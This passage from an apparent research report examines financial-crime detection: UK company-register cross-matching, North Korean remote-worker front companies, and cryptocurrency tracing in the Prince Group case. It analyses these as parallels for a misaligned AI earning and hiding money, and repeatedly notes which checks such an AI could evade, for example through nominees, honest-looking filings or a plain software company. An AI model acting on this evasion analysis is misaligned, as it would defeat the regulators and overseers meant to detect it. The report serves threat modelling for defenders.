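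*Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World* (2026) reports that shared training on real transactions from five Japanese banks caught fraud that individual banks had missed. This is encouraging, but fraud is easier to learn from than laundering because victims' complaints provide the labels. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) addresses the problem of hidden networks more directly. It tested a method for finding laundering groups that span several institutions, and reports that the method was effective on what it calls the largest real-world transaction graph available.

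Losavio and Fenoglio tested how much banks would have to share, starting with what each bank already knows. A payment between two banks appears in the records of both, so Kestrel's bank, for example, knows about the payments from Heron and to Lapwing and can use them to estimate what those accounts are like. They then tested whether it helped to add either two transaction counts for each outside account or the other bank's much more detailed model data. The counts remained useful even under strong privacy protection, but the detailed data needed so much random noise that it stopped being useful before it was meaningfully private.

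Governments could avoid the problem by collecting the payments themselves. Most of Moldindconbank's Laundromat payments were in dollars and passed through New York, so the German Marshall Fund argues that a central database of international payments would have made them visible to the US government. In 2004, Congress authorised the Treasury to build one. Australia, Canada and Norway already run such systems nationally.

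## The British company register and cross-matching

Banks keep payment records confidential, but Britain publishes its company register, so anyone can download it and look for hidden groups of companies. Registry cross-matching compares a register's entries with one another and with other records to find contradictions and hidden links. Howard Wilkinson did this by hand when he compared Lantana's public accounts with Danske Bank's records, and a computer can do it for millions of companies. The method doesn't require evidence of a crime, so it could also work on an AI with lawful income.

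### What the register records

Since 30 June 2016, most British companies have had to name their beneficial owners, whom British law calls people with significant control (PSCs). A PSC holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence in some other way. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives the example of a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves its major decisions. The public entry includes the person's name, nationality, month and year of birth, and correspondence address. A company may name another company as its owner only if the second company discloses its own owners or has shares traded on an approved stock exchange.

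For years nobody checked these entries. According to Global Witness, a group that campaigns against corruption, Companies House had no duty to verify them, no investigative powers and no right to refuse a request to form a company. Service providers had to identify their clients, but Companies House, which handled 40% of new companies directly, did not. It had six people to police the ownership entries of 4 million companies, and 20 from January 2018. By comparison, the department that pays state benefits had 3,765 people looking for fraud and error.

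A false entry could in theory lead to two years in prison, but by mid-2018 the authorities had not fined anyone over an ownership filing. The business ministry (BEIS)'s *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019) recommended keeping the register.

### Rules run on ten million records

Global Witness and DataKind UK, whose volunteers do data science for good causes, analysed more than 10 million company records. Global Witness's *Groundbreaking analysis of the owners of UK companies* (2018) announced the results, which describe the register as of 1 March 2018. Most of their tests were rules that a program could apply to every company.

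| Flag a company if... | Companies flagged | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| It states that it has no PSC | 335,010 | It has five equal shareholders |
| Its owner is a foreign company from a country with no approved stock exchange | 10,150 | Someone misunderstood the rules |
| Its owner controls more than 100 companies | Over 9,000 | The owner sells ready-made companies |
| Its chain of owners leads back to itself | 328 | Someone made a filing mistake |
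| Its owner is a disqualified director | 345 | The ban covers running companies, not owning shares |
| It shares an owner, officer or postcode with a suspected laundering company | 7,848 | They rent offices in the same building |
| Its address is a "company factory" with thousands of companies | Over 208,000 | It is a small firm that rents a mailbox |

To find circular ownership, the program looks up the company named as the owner, then that company's owner, and so on. If it returns to the company it started from, no human appears in the loop. British law prohibits circular shareholding, so this rule should flag very few honest companies.

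Another rule flagged impossible birth dates. Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021) repeats Global Witness's finding that about 4,000 owners were listed as under two years old and one as not yet born. A toddler can legally own shares but can't run a company. Many of these dates were probably typing errors, and Companies House has since added age prompts to its form.

The rule about companies with no owner is weak by itself, because it flags about 8% of the register. Global Witness also gives a higher count, 381,052, elsewhere. The rule also catches honest mistakes. In 2018, newspapers found that a property company had declared no person with significant control (PSC), although Jeremy Hunt, a cabinet minister, and his wife each held more than 25% of it. His spokesman blamed an accountant's error.

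Grouping the companies by address makes the rule much more useful, because an investigator could visit a few dozen addresses where most companies declare no owner, but could not visit 335,010 companies. At addresses with more than 100 companies, an average of 3% declared no owner, but at some addresses 99% did. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of 1,157 companies declared none, and a man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion directed 761 of them.

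Only 31 people controlled more than 100 companies each. Michael Gleissner, an entrepreneur who has registered many trade marks, had the most, with 1,193. The second, who ran an agency that sells ready-made companies, had 997, and the third had 639. Global Witness also reported that five owners controlled more than 6,000 companies between them, but the counts above imply a maximum of 4,107. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that people are hard to tell apart in the register, partly because owners often give different addresses for different companies.

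By contrast, more than 800 people each directed over 100 companies. This suggests many companies with professional nominee directors named somebody else as the owner, as the law intended.

Finally, the program added up each company's red flags, and 2,682 companies had three or more. Global Witness did not claim that these companies were guilty, and without follow-up investigations nobody can calculate the method's precision. A year later, Global Witness's *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* repeated the analysis and found that thousands of companies could still avoid naming their real owners.

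A careful AI would have no reason to list a toddler as an owner or to set up companies that own each other in a loop. It would find it harder to keep the same details from appearing under several companies, because each company would need a different person and address.

### Scottish limited partnerships

Scottish limited partnerships (SLPs) provide the clearest sign that ownership rules can deter people. An SLP is a legal person, like a company, but it need not file accounts if one of its partners is a limited company. The Russian Laundromat used large numbers of SLPs. Comsure repeats a finding that more than 40% of the registered owners of SLPs were citizens of former Soviet countries or companies formed there, compared with 0.1% for ordinary limited companies.

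Scottish limited partnerships had to start naming their owners in June 2017. In the last quarter of that year, people registered 80% fewer of them than at the peak in late 2015. However, the peak came eighteen months before the new rule, so bad publicity may explain part of the fall.

In March 2018, 35% of existing SLPs said they had not yet finished identifying their owners. Nobody had fined them, although the law allowed fines of £500 a day. Global Witness also found a small but significant rise in Northern Irish, English and Welsh limited partnerships, which did not have to name their owners. Some users had apparently switched to these forms, as an AI could.

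That gap is closing slowly. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) says that limited partnerships will have to give their partners' names and dates of birth and file an annual statement, but that the government had still not made the necessary regulations in March 2026.

### Schemes actually stopped

Finding an anomaly rarely stopped a scheme. After an early version of the Global Witness analysis, Companies House wrote to 2,500 companies with owners in secrecy jurisdictions and improved its forms. Its first prosecution for false company information came in March 2018, against Kevin Brewer, who had registered politicians as directors without their knowledge to show that nobody checked. He was fined £12,000.

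Suspicious entries also stayed on the register while investigators pursued the same companies for other reasons. Ukraine's PrivatBank alleges that its former owners took $1.7 billion through loans to shell companies, and the former owners deny it. Three British companies allegedly received most of the money. In 2017, after Ukraine had nationalised the bank, all three filed statements that they had reason to believe they had no person with significant control. The register accepted the statements, and the allegations arose from the bank's collapse.

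The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House power to query filings, remove misleading entries and share data with other agencies. Companies House now refers cases to the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates company misconduct.

| Result | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Registered office addresses removed | 151,000 | To March 2026 |
| Owners' addresses removed | 95,200 | To March 2026 |
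| Documents removed | 22,900 | To March 2026 |
| Companies on the fast route to strike-off | 920 | Past year |
| Cases shared with or referred to the Insolvency Service | 231 | Year to March 2026 |
| Investigations opened as a result | 19 | Year to March 2026 |
| Active companies wound up after referral | 5 | Year to March 2026 |

The numbers fall sharply between cleaning the register and closing a company. Some investigations will take longer than a year, so the last two figures should rise. The table doesn't separate cases that began with a data match from those that began with a complaint, such as a letter from a householder whose address a stranger had used.

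Five companies, including Automarket Europe and Integra Group, are the clearest example of a scheme stopped because of the register. They shared addresses, directors and shareholders, and had no genuine business, but one claimed a turnover of £642 million. Their accounts named reputable accountants as auditors without the accountants' knowledge. Companies House referred the companies to the Insolvency Service, and the High Court shut them down. These accounts were absurd, though, and an AI with a small, real business could file accurate ones.

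In another case, the High Court closed three connected firms that had helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 companies without any money laundering checks. The investigation began with the Insolvency Service's own intelligence work. Companies House also supplied data for police raids on high-street businesses in October 2025. The National Crime Agency led the raids, which resulted in 924 arrests and the seizure of £10.7 million. Companies House does not credit any seizure to a register match.

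### Identity verification

From 18 November 2025, nobody could form a British company until its directors had verified their identities. New people with significant control (PSCs) have 14 days to verify, and existing directors had to verify when their company filed its next annual confirmation statement. People can verify online with photo ID or through an authorised agent. They then receive a personal code, which they link to each of their roles.

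Take-up was slow at first. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had verified by the end of June 2026. By November, around 90% of live companies had complied and people had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026). The checks also led to over 75,000 corrections to personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that another 11.4% of companies were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

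Some owners may have closed their companies to avoid the check. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Companies House received 139,000 applications to strike off a company, about 27,000 more than in the same period a year earlier. Others may have closed unused companies because the new paperwork reminded them to.

Penalties have been small. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the agency's first convictions for identity verification offences, with fines of £80, £166 and £307. Mondaq's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding real world impact* reports 192 penalty notices and only 12 payments in a pilot of civil penalties for other failures. Courts act more often on ordinary filing offences. *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says* (Young, 2026) adds that 23 directors were disqualified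 in the same period.

False entries can persist in several ways. *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* explains that identity checks will not cover limited partnerships, companies that act as directors, or the officers of corporate owners until later. A company that declares no person with significant control has no owner to verify, although it still needs a verified director. Agents are another weakness. They had verified 783,000 people by March 2026, and Companies House had suspended 74 agents and removed 56. The agency's intelligence assessment lists complicit agents and front directors among the common forms of abuse.

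A fictitious director might also never respond. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* looked for this by comparing late filings with verification records. A company can't file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, so a fictitious director should leave the statement overdue.

Shareflo, which sells company administration software, found 52,397 active companies that were seriously overdue on 1 September 2026 but had not been a year earlier. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had filed. Another 5,321 had directors who had all verified elsewhere. The remaining 33,675 each had at least one director who showed no sign of having verified. The study doesn't establish that any of these companies is fraudulent, and some directors may just have ignored the letters. But the test looks for what is missing from a company's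 records, so it could flag a company that an AI controlled through a nominee who had died or lost interest.

According to *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database* (Liang, 2026), Companies House joined the database in September 2026, which gives it more data to compare with its own. This should expose people with a record of fraud, but not a nominee with a clean history.

### The American retreat

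The United States, by contrast, created a confidential database of company owners for law enforcement and other authorised users under its 2021 disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act. About 32 million companies were due to report their owners. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the exemption for domestic companies in March 2025 left only about 20,000 foreign ones. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not American ones.

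FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. A congressional watchdog had warned in May that the exemptions left gaps in ownership information, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners.

On 27 October, mostly Democratic-led states sued, arguing that the government cannot repeal a law with a rule. Singh (2026), in *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, counts 21 states and the District of Columbia, while The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) counts 20 and the District. The states want the court to overturn the rules and stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to complete by February 2027. If the states won after FinCEN had deleted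 the data, companies would have to report again.

Banks must still identify owners when a company opens an account. But each bank sees only its own customers, so nobody could search all American companies for one person who owns hundreds of them. New York has its own disclosure law for LLCs, but Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, describes it as narrower than originally intended.

### Europe's restricted access

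The European Union kept its registers but restricted who can read them. A 2018 directive required every member state to open its ownership register to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg. It held that unrestricted access seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went further than was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost immediately.

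A 2024 EU directive opens beneficial ownership registers to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering, and gives those who run the registers the power to check what companies report. Member states had until July 2026 to adopt the access rules and have until July 2027 for most of the rest. From 10 July 2027, an accompanying regulation will apply one detailed definition of a beneficial owner throughout the EU.

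European registers may therefore become more accurate while fewer outsiders can test them. Global Witness could find ownership loops and overused addresses only because it had the whole British register. Someone who is only allowed to look up one company at a time can't run such checks. Public access also greatly increases use. After Britain stopped charging for company data in 2015, searches rose from about 6 million a year to over 2 billion. By contrast, the confidential system through which Britain and its overseas territories exchange ownership information was used just over 70 times in the two years to mid-2018.

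### What a verified identity proves

Identity verification makes it much harder to form a company with an invented director or a stolen name, because a verified identity is good evidence that the person exists and agreed to the check. It doesn't show that the person makes the company's decisions. *Companies House identity verification*, guidance from the accountancy body ACCA, distinguishes an agent's identity check from customer due diligence, which also covers ownership and purpose.

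Someone fronting a company for an AI, knowingly or not, would pass the identity check without lying. They would not need to live in Britain. *Verify your identity for Companies House* lists a biometric passport from any country among the accepted documents, so a nominee could be far from any British investigator who wanted to interview them.

The personal codes may be more useful than the check itself. Global Witness had asked for a unique number for each owner, so that nobody would have to guess whether similar entries referred to the same person. Companies House should now be able to count how many companies each verified person runs or owns. If it questioned everyone with more than five, an AI that wanted the 183 companies in the earlier example would have to find and keep at least 37 people to avoid being questioned, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

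## North Korean remote workers and their front companies

For years, North Korea has used real people who can pass identity checks on somebody else's behalf. It has sent thousands of IT workers abroad, many to China and Russia, to take remote jobs at American companies under other people's names. They write real software for ordinary wages, while paid helpers in the United States supply addresses, bank accounts and front companies. The scheme is the closest human parallel to an AI that earns its own money, because the employer knows the worker only through messages, calls and finished work.

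The workers need the disguise because of sanctions. Since 2016 the United States has cut North Korea off from the US financial system, and Americans generally may not do business with its government or pay for its workers' services.

### How the scheme works

A U.S. Department of Justice (2025) indictment in Massachusetts details the structure used by a group that earned at least $5 million from more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024. Two American members, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, have since pleaded guilty. The other defendants are still at large, so the claims about them remain allegations.

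| Part of the scheme | In the Massachusetts case | Would an AI need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Teams abroad, some under a manager who ran an IT firm in North Korea | No, it could do the work itself |
| Identities | Names and numbers of more than 80 Americans | Only to get hired as an employee |
| Laptop hosts | At least six people in New Jersey, New York and California | Only if an employer insisted on its own laptop |
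| Front companies | Three New Jersey LLCs | Yes, to hold a bank account and sign contracts |
| Route home | Accounts in China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates | No |

Employers often send a new remote worker a laptop. In this scheme, the laptop goes to the home of an American, who keeps it running so that the worker can use it from abroad. The employer sees a login from New Jersey, for example. Investigators call a home with many such laptops a laptop farm.

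Some Americans knowingly lend their identities to the workers. *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* (2025) describes three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia, two of whom had also taken drug tests for the workers. One of the three, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397. The others received $3,450 and $4,500, while the workers earned about $1.28 million.

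The manager of the North Korean firm told Kejia Wang to create a US company through which the firm's employees could find work. Wang registered Hopana Tech LLC in January 2021, and he and Zhenxing Wang later registered two more companies. All three claimed to develop software but had no employees or operations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026). Employers paid about $4.5 million into the companies' accounts, most of the group's revenue.

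The founders were American citizens who gave their own home addresses, so they would have passed an identity check like Britain's.

A front company can also supply workers. Erick Prince's company, Taggcar Inc., contracted to provide "certified" IT workers to American firms from 2020 to 2024, though he knew the workers were abroad and using false names. This arrangement would suit an AI because a customer who hires a company may not ask who does the work. The FBI (2025) warns employers that North Koreans commonly get into companies through contract work.

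Most of the money then leaves the country. About 81% of what employers paid into Hopana Tech's main bank account went to accounts linked to the overseas members, mainly accounts of Chinese companies. The six American helpers kept at least $696,000, or up to 14% of the group's revenue. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that the US Treasury has accused two Russians of each converting about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company. The Treasury also sanctioned the leader of a delegation in Russia whose job was to make sure workers met their earnings targets.

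### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her homes in Minnesota and Arizona. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Christina Chapman* (2024), a stranger on LinkedIn asked her in March 2020 to "be the U.S. face" of a company. From October 2020 to October 2023 she hosted laptops, helped workers with their paperwork and deposited some of their wage cheques in her own account.

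The workers got jobs at 309 US companies under 68 stolen identities and generated more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The earlier figure in the indictment was $6.8 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison.

Chapman knew some of the risks. She told the workers that she could go to "FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents" and asked them to find somebody else to complete the forms, but she offered to keep sending the forms. When a worker wanted to receive wages through her bank account, she worried that the government would notice large payments going abroad. LoPucki argued that human helpers restrain software by refusing to do some things. Chapman's objections were mostly about the risk to herself, and they didn't stop the scheme.

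She also kept detailed records, which investigators found. She had labelled laptops with the employer's name and the matching false identity, and agents seized more than 90 of them from her home in October 2023. Her messages to the workers make up much of the indictment.

The IRS didn't explain in its announcement what first led investigators to Chapman. Fox News reports that they noticed dozens of remote hires at the same Arizona address, and logins from unexpected countries. An individual employer might have had only one worker there, so it would have had trouble noticing that the address was shared. Staffing firms made the pattern even harder to see. One cybersecurity contractor hired nine people connected to the group, all through such firms.

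Government records contained other clues. Employers reported $6.3 million in false wages under 38 names. One of these people appeared to have earned $486,728 in 2022. Employers submitted another name to the government's employment check 14 times in about 13 months. Some honest contractors hold several jobs, but a computer could easily have flagged these names for review. Neither pattern appears to have started the investigation.

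Fortune (2025) reports that people whose identities the workers used faced false tax liabilities, and that one could not get unemployment benefit because a worker was using their Social Security number. An AI that earned money in its own company's name would not give anyone these reasons to complain.

### The checks that worked

Workers linked to Chapman tried and failed three times to get contract jobs at US government agencies. One worker never provided the fingerprints that Immigration and Customs Enforcement required. The Federal Protective Service sent another worker instructions for a fingerprint appointment, and he quit within two weeks, citing a death in the family. The third attended a meeting at the General Services Administration but could not say anything beyond introducing himself, and the agency dropped him five days later.

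An AI that speaks fluently would probably have got through the meeting. It would have needed a human to give fingerprints, but such a person may now be easier to find. In October 2026, the FBI warned that North Koreans were paying Americans to provide fingerprints, take urine tests and appear on camera (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). A fingerprint check also works only if somebody compares the prints with those of the person whose identity the worker is using.

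Checks on payments were less effective in the Massachusetts case. In September 2023, an employee of a payment firm asked Kejia Wang why his company had received a deposit in another person's name. Wang replied that the person was an engineer his company had hired and outsourced to the client. The account kept receiving employers' money for almost another year. A call to the client would probably have exposed the lie, because the client thought it had hired the engineer directly. An AI could invent a similar explanation in seconds, so banks need to confirm such answers with someone other than the customer.

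### The searches of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* (2025) indicates that 21 of these searches took place that month and eight in October 2024. Investigators also seized 29 financial accounts, which held only tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the Massachusetts group's $5 million had presumably gone abroad or to its helpers by then.

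The same announcement included charges against four North Koreans over cryptocurrency thefts from two employers. One allegedly stole about $175,000 after nine months in his job, and another about $740,000 after fifteen. One of the accused had recommended a new colleague, who was another North Korean using a false name.

In April 2026 a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92. The largest recent operation came that September, when the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 homes in Texas. The Straits Times' *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* (2026) reported the results in October, along with the arrests of two Americans. The Justice Department accuses the two Americans of helping workers earn about $3 million from more than 70 employers (*Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean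 Remote IT Worker Schemes*, 2026). Prosecutors say a third American ran a shell company for the scheme, but they have not charged him.

The department credits close cooperation with private companies for the Texas operation. CrowdStrike, a security firm, had been watching for the group on its customers' networks, so it could compare activity at many employers, which no single employer could do. Even so, researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* (2026).

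### How long the groups lasted

| Case | Period | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia identity lenders | September 2019 to November 2022 | None given |
| Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | Shared address and foreign logins, according to Fox News |
| Taggcar | June 2020 to August 2024 | None given |
| Massachusetts group | 2021 to October 2024 | None given |
| Ohio indictment (the two arrests of October 2026) | 2019 to July 2025 | None given |
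| Three jobs at US agencies | Five days to about four months | Missing fingerprints, and silence in meetings |

The groups lasted three to six years, but individual jobs were often much shorter. The jobs described in detail in the Massachusetts indictment lasted between about six weeks and sixteen months. Losing a job did little harm to a group because it could apply elsewhere under another name.

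A California defence contractor hired three of the group's workers in early 2024 and sent their laptops to homes in New Jersey, New York and California, so a search for shared addresses would have found nothing. The contractor stopped paying all three at about the same time that April, which suggests it had discovered a connection. The group kept operating for about six more months, until the FBI searched its members' homes.

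Helpers' mistakes provided evidence in several cases, even when they did not prompt the investigation. Kejia Wang marked bank transfers to his hosts with notes such as "NY November Laptops". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who rented out stolen identities, left a link to Chapman when he sent a computer from his laptop farm in Virginia to hers at an unhappy customer's request. The role of informants is harder to assess. The State Department offers up to $5 million for information about North Korea's finances, but the announcements of these cases do not credit an informant.

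### What the workers earn

US agencies estimated in May 2022 that one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year, and that the workers together brought in hundreds of millions of dollars. Fortune cites a United Nations estimate of up to $600 million a year. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the US Treasury put the 2024 total at nearly $800 million, and Holland & Knight (2026) gives $800 million as an annual figure. Neither firm explains how the figure was calculated.

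The estimate of $800 million a year is at least arithmetically plausible, since it would take about 2,700 workers earning $300,000 each, or 8,000 earning $100,000. But the criminal cases over the Chapman, Massachusetts and Ohio schemes, together with the guilty pleas announced in November 2025, account for only about $27 million over several years, or 3% of the estimate for a single year. Either the estimate is much too high or prosecutors have reached only a small part of the scheme.

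The three largest cases brought in roughly $55,000, $50,000 and $43,000 per employer. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that the model behind a very active agent costs $75 a day to run, so $50,000 would keep one running for almost two years. One ordinary software job could therefore support an AI for a long time, if the AI could get hired and collect the pay.

### AI in the workers' jobs

North Korean workers already use AI to do these jobs. In a threat report from August 2025, Anthropic described workers who used Claude to invent professional histories, pass coding tests and complete their work once hired. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. North Korea had previously needed years to train such workers, which limited how many it could send out. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users tried to automate job applications in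 ways that resembled the North Korean schemes.

Fortune also reports that workers use AI to build false personas around real people's identities. It cites CrowdStrike's finding that infiltrations of companies rose 220% in twelve months, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

In the cases Anthropic described, AI did much of the work that the employer was paying for, while the North Koreans supplied the goals, identities and accounts. Employers would have difficulty telling from the code alone that a worker had no human behind it, since many honest programmers use the same AI tools.

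Some North Korean remote workers now hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do their whole jobs for a fraction of the salary, according to the FBI's October 2026 warning. An employer may therefore interview one person, receive work from a second and pay a third. Even a thorough interview would not reveal who controls the arrangement.

### How far the parallel goes

Human helpers have been cheap and fairly easy to recruit. The FBI says that North Koreans look for Americans in financial trouble and often pose as Chinese nationals or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Chapman claimed not to know that a sanctioned country was involved. Her assistants knew even less, because she had not told them about the borrowed identities. Investigators who questioned an AI's helpers might similarly learn about the laptops and payments but nothing about who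 was giving the orders.

North Korea's role weakens the parallel with a misaligned AI. The state organises the workers and sets their earnings targets, but its involvement also makes them a national security priority for other governments. The US and ten allied nations issued a joint alert about them in July 2026, and FBI counterintelligence staff help to pursue them because their wages fund weapons. An AI would have no government to support it, but if it operated through an unremarkable software company, it would not attract this kind of attention.

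North Korean workers also have to send their wages home, through payments to China and elsewhere that banks can question and investigators can trace. An AI could instead leave its earnings in an American account and spend them on American servers.

Finally, sanctions make the workers' pay illegal even if they do good work. But Chapman and the Wangs pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering offences rather than sanctions violations. The workers' wages were the proceeds of fraud because they had lied to employers about who they were. An AI that took a job under a stolen identity would create the same kind of case. If it instead sold software through a company with a real owner, prosecutors might have no fraud to charge, and the AI would not need a laptop farm or another person's Social Security number.

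## Prince Group and the tracing of cryptocurrency

An AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet could avoid banks as long as it spent only cryptocurrency, but most such payments appear on a public ledger. The case of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, illustrates how much investigators can learn from the ledger and where they still need information from a bank, an exchange or someone's private files.

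Chen Zhi founded Prince Group in about 2015. It owned a bank, hotels and property developers, and ran more than 100 businesses in over 30 countries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, it also ran compounds where trafficked workers, often under threat of violence, befriended strangers online and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. In October 2025 prosecutors charged Chen with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. They also sought the forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the U.S. government already held. Chen denies the charges, and they remain unproven.

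### Shell companies with exchange accounts

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) describes dozens of shell companies that did little except move money. Two of them, Future Technology Investment (FTI) in the Cayman Islands and Amber Hill in the British Virgin Islands, had the same director and held accounts at a US bank and at US cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap digital coins for dollars. The companies could therefore hold both bitcoin and dollars without Chen's name on the accounts.

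When the director opened FTI's bank account in January 2019, the forms listed its source of income as "personal wealth" and its expected deposits as about $2 million a month. In February the account received $28 million. Amber Hill made the same forecast and received $22.5 million in one month of 2020. FinCEN had listed this kind of mismatch as a warning sign in 2006, and a computer could easily have checked for it. The bank later settled with regulators over alleged failures to monitor payments, particularly those of cryptocurrency customers. An AI could avoid the mismatch by forecasting its deposits honestly.

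Company records listed people other than Chen Zhi as owners. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* names Chen Xiuling, also known as Karen Chen, as the ultimate owner on paper of numerous group companies at the same Singapore address. One of them managed Chen Zhi's yacht. Cross-matching registry records could have connected these companies to one another, but it would have identified her as their owner instead of him.

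### Why mining made good cover

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running computers that verify transactions. Prince Group allegedly used stolen money to fund mining businesses, including Warp Data, in Laos, and Lubian, which operated in China and Iran and was once the world's sixth-largest bitcoin miner. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes Chen's boast that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". A new coin has no previous owner, so nothing on the ledger connects it to a victim.

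A company can also use a profitable business to explain where its money came from. Bitcoin mining is especially convenient for this because a mine needs no customers, so a bank has nobody to ask to confirm an invoice. Mining income also rises and falls with the price of bitcoin, which makes a sudden increase less suspicious.

But investigators could use the ledger to compare Lubian with other mining operations. Most mining operations' addresses get over 80–90% of their funds from newly mined coins, while Lubian's got only 30%. Prosecutors infer that the group was mixing in other money. In another case, coins from an exchange reached an address in nearly the same amounts, and at nearly the same times, as coins from a group of miners. All the money would have looked like mining income to anyone who checked only that address, but once investigators traced both streams, the close match became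 evidence of a disguise.

An AI with a real software business would have better cover than this, because it would have no stolen money to mix in.

### Tracing a payment step by step

One theft in the complaint shows how tracing works. In July and August 2021, a victim in California sent scammers more than $400,000 in cryptocurrency.

1. **Start from a known payment.** The victim's exchange account showed which address received the money. An address is a string of characters that works like an account number, but nobody has to give a name to create one.
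2. **Follow the ledger.** A blockchain, the public ledger of a cryptocurrency, records the amount, time and addresses of each payment. The victim's money passed through a second address to a third, which sent more than $350,000 to a fourth.
3. **Group the addresses.** A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, but the sender needs the private key, a kind of password, for each. Addresses that pay together therefore probably have the same owner. The FBI linked four of the addresses holding the disputed bitcoin to Lubian this way. One carried the note "Lubian.com" on the ledger, and the other three had paid jointly with it.
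4. **Find a name.** Usually this comes from an exchange that has identified its customer. For the California theft it came from Chen's own records, which described an earlier transfer into the fourth address.

The third step can go wrong, because some services deliberately combine strangers' payments to make tracing harder.

The FBI used these methods to trace how about 61,230 of the disputed bitcoin, nearly half the total, reached Chen's wallets.

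| Source of the coins | Bitcoin | Where investigators could get a name |
|---|---|---|
| New coins sent directly to a Lubian address in about 1,477 payments | 11,116 | The note on a linked address |
| Mostly new coins, many sent through FTI's and Amber Hill's exchange accounts | 26,115 | Two US exchanges |
| Coins from an exchange in China | 23,999 | The Chinese exchange, which does not respond to US legal requests |

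Chen's associates often split coins among many addresses and then recombined them. In one example, money from miners went through 22 addresses before it was recombined in one. This would confuse someone tracing the coins by hand, but software can follow every branch, and machine-learning programs trained on bitcoin data might flag the pattern. Recombining the coins also suggests that one person controlled all the branches.

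### Where the trail breaks

Exchanges interrupt the trail because they usually pool customers' coins. A customer who deposits coins at one address can withdraw different coins from another, and only the exchange's internal records connect the two. The FBI sorted Chen's 25 addresses into 13 groups, and ten of the groups got much of their money through the Chinese exchange. According to the US Department of Justice, Prince Group's executives knew US investigators could not see what happened there.

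Cash causes a similar gap. Launderers sold stolen coins for cash and used it to buy clean bitcoin, and no ledger recorded the cash payments.

Mixing stolen coins with others makes tracing ambiguous even when every payment is visible. If one transaction combines 60 stolen coins with 40 mined ones and sends 50 to each of two addresses, either address could have received between 10 and 50 stolen coins. The ledger doesn't show how many each received, so investigators have to choose an accounting rule.

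Tracing therefore depends on regulated firms that identify their customers, keep records and answer legal requests. Even then, the name on an account may belong to a nominee. FTI's and Amber Hill's accounts, for example, led to their director. Chen's own list of wallet addresses and seed phrases, the series of words that can be used to recreate a private key, linked him to the wallets. An AI would also need to store its keys somewhere, but investigators would have to find the right computer.

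### What exposed the group

Prosecutors have not said what triggered the investigation. Prince Group had allegedly run scams for about ten years by the time of the indictment, and there were several early leads.

The best-documented line of investigation into Prince Group began with victims. In 2022 the FBI broke up a money laundering network in New York and identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at one of the group's compounds. The victims had sent money to bank accounts in the names of shell companies in Brooklyn and Queens. The U.S. Department of the Treasury describes this operation but does not say that it started the wider case.

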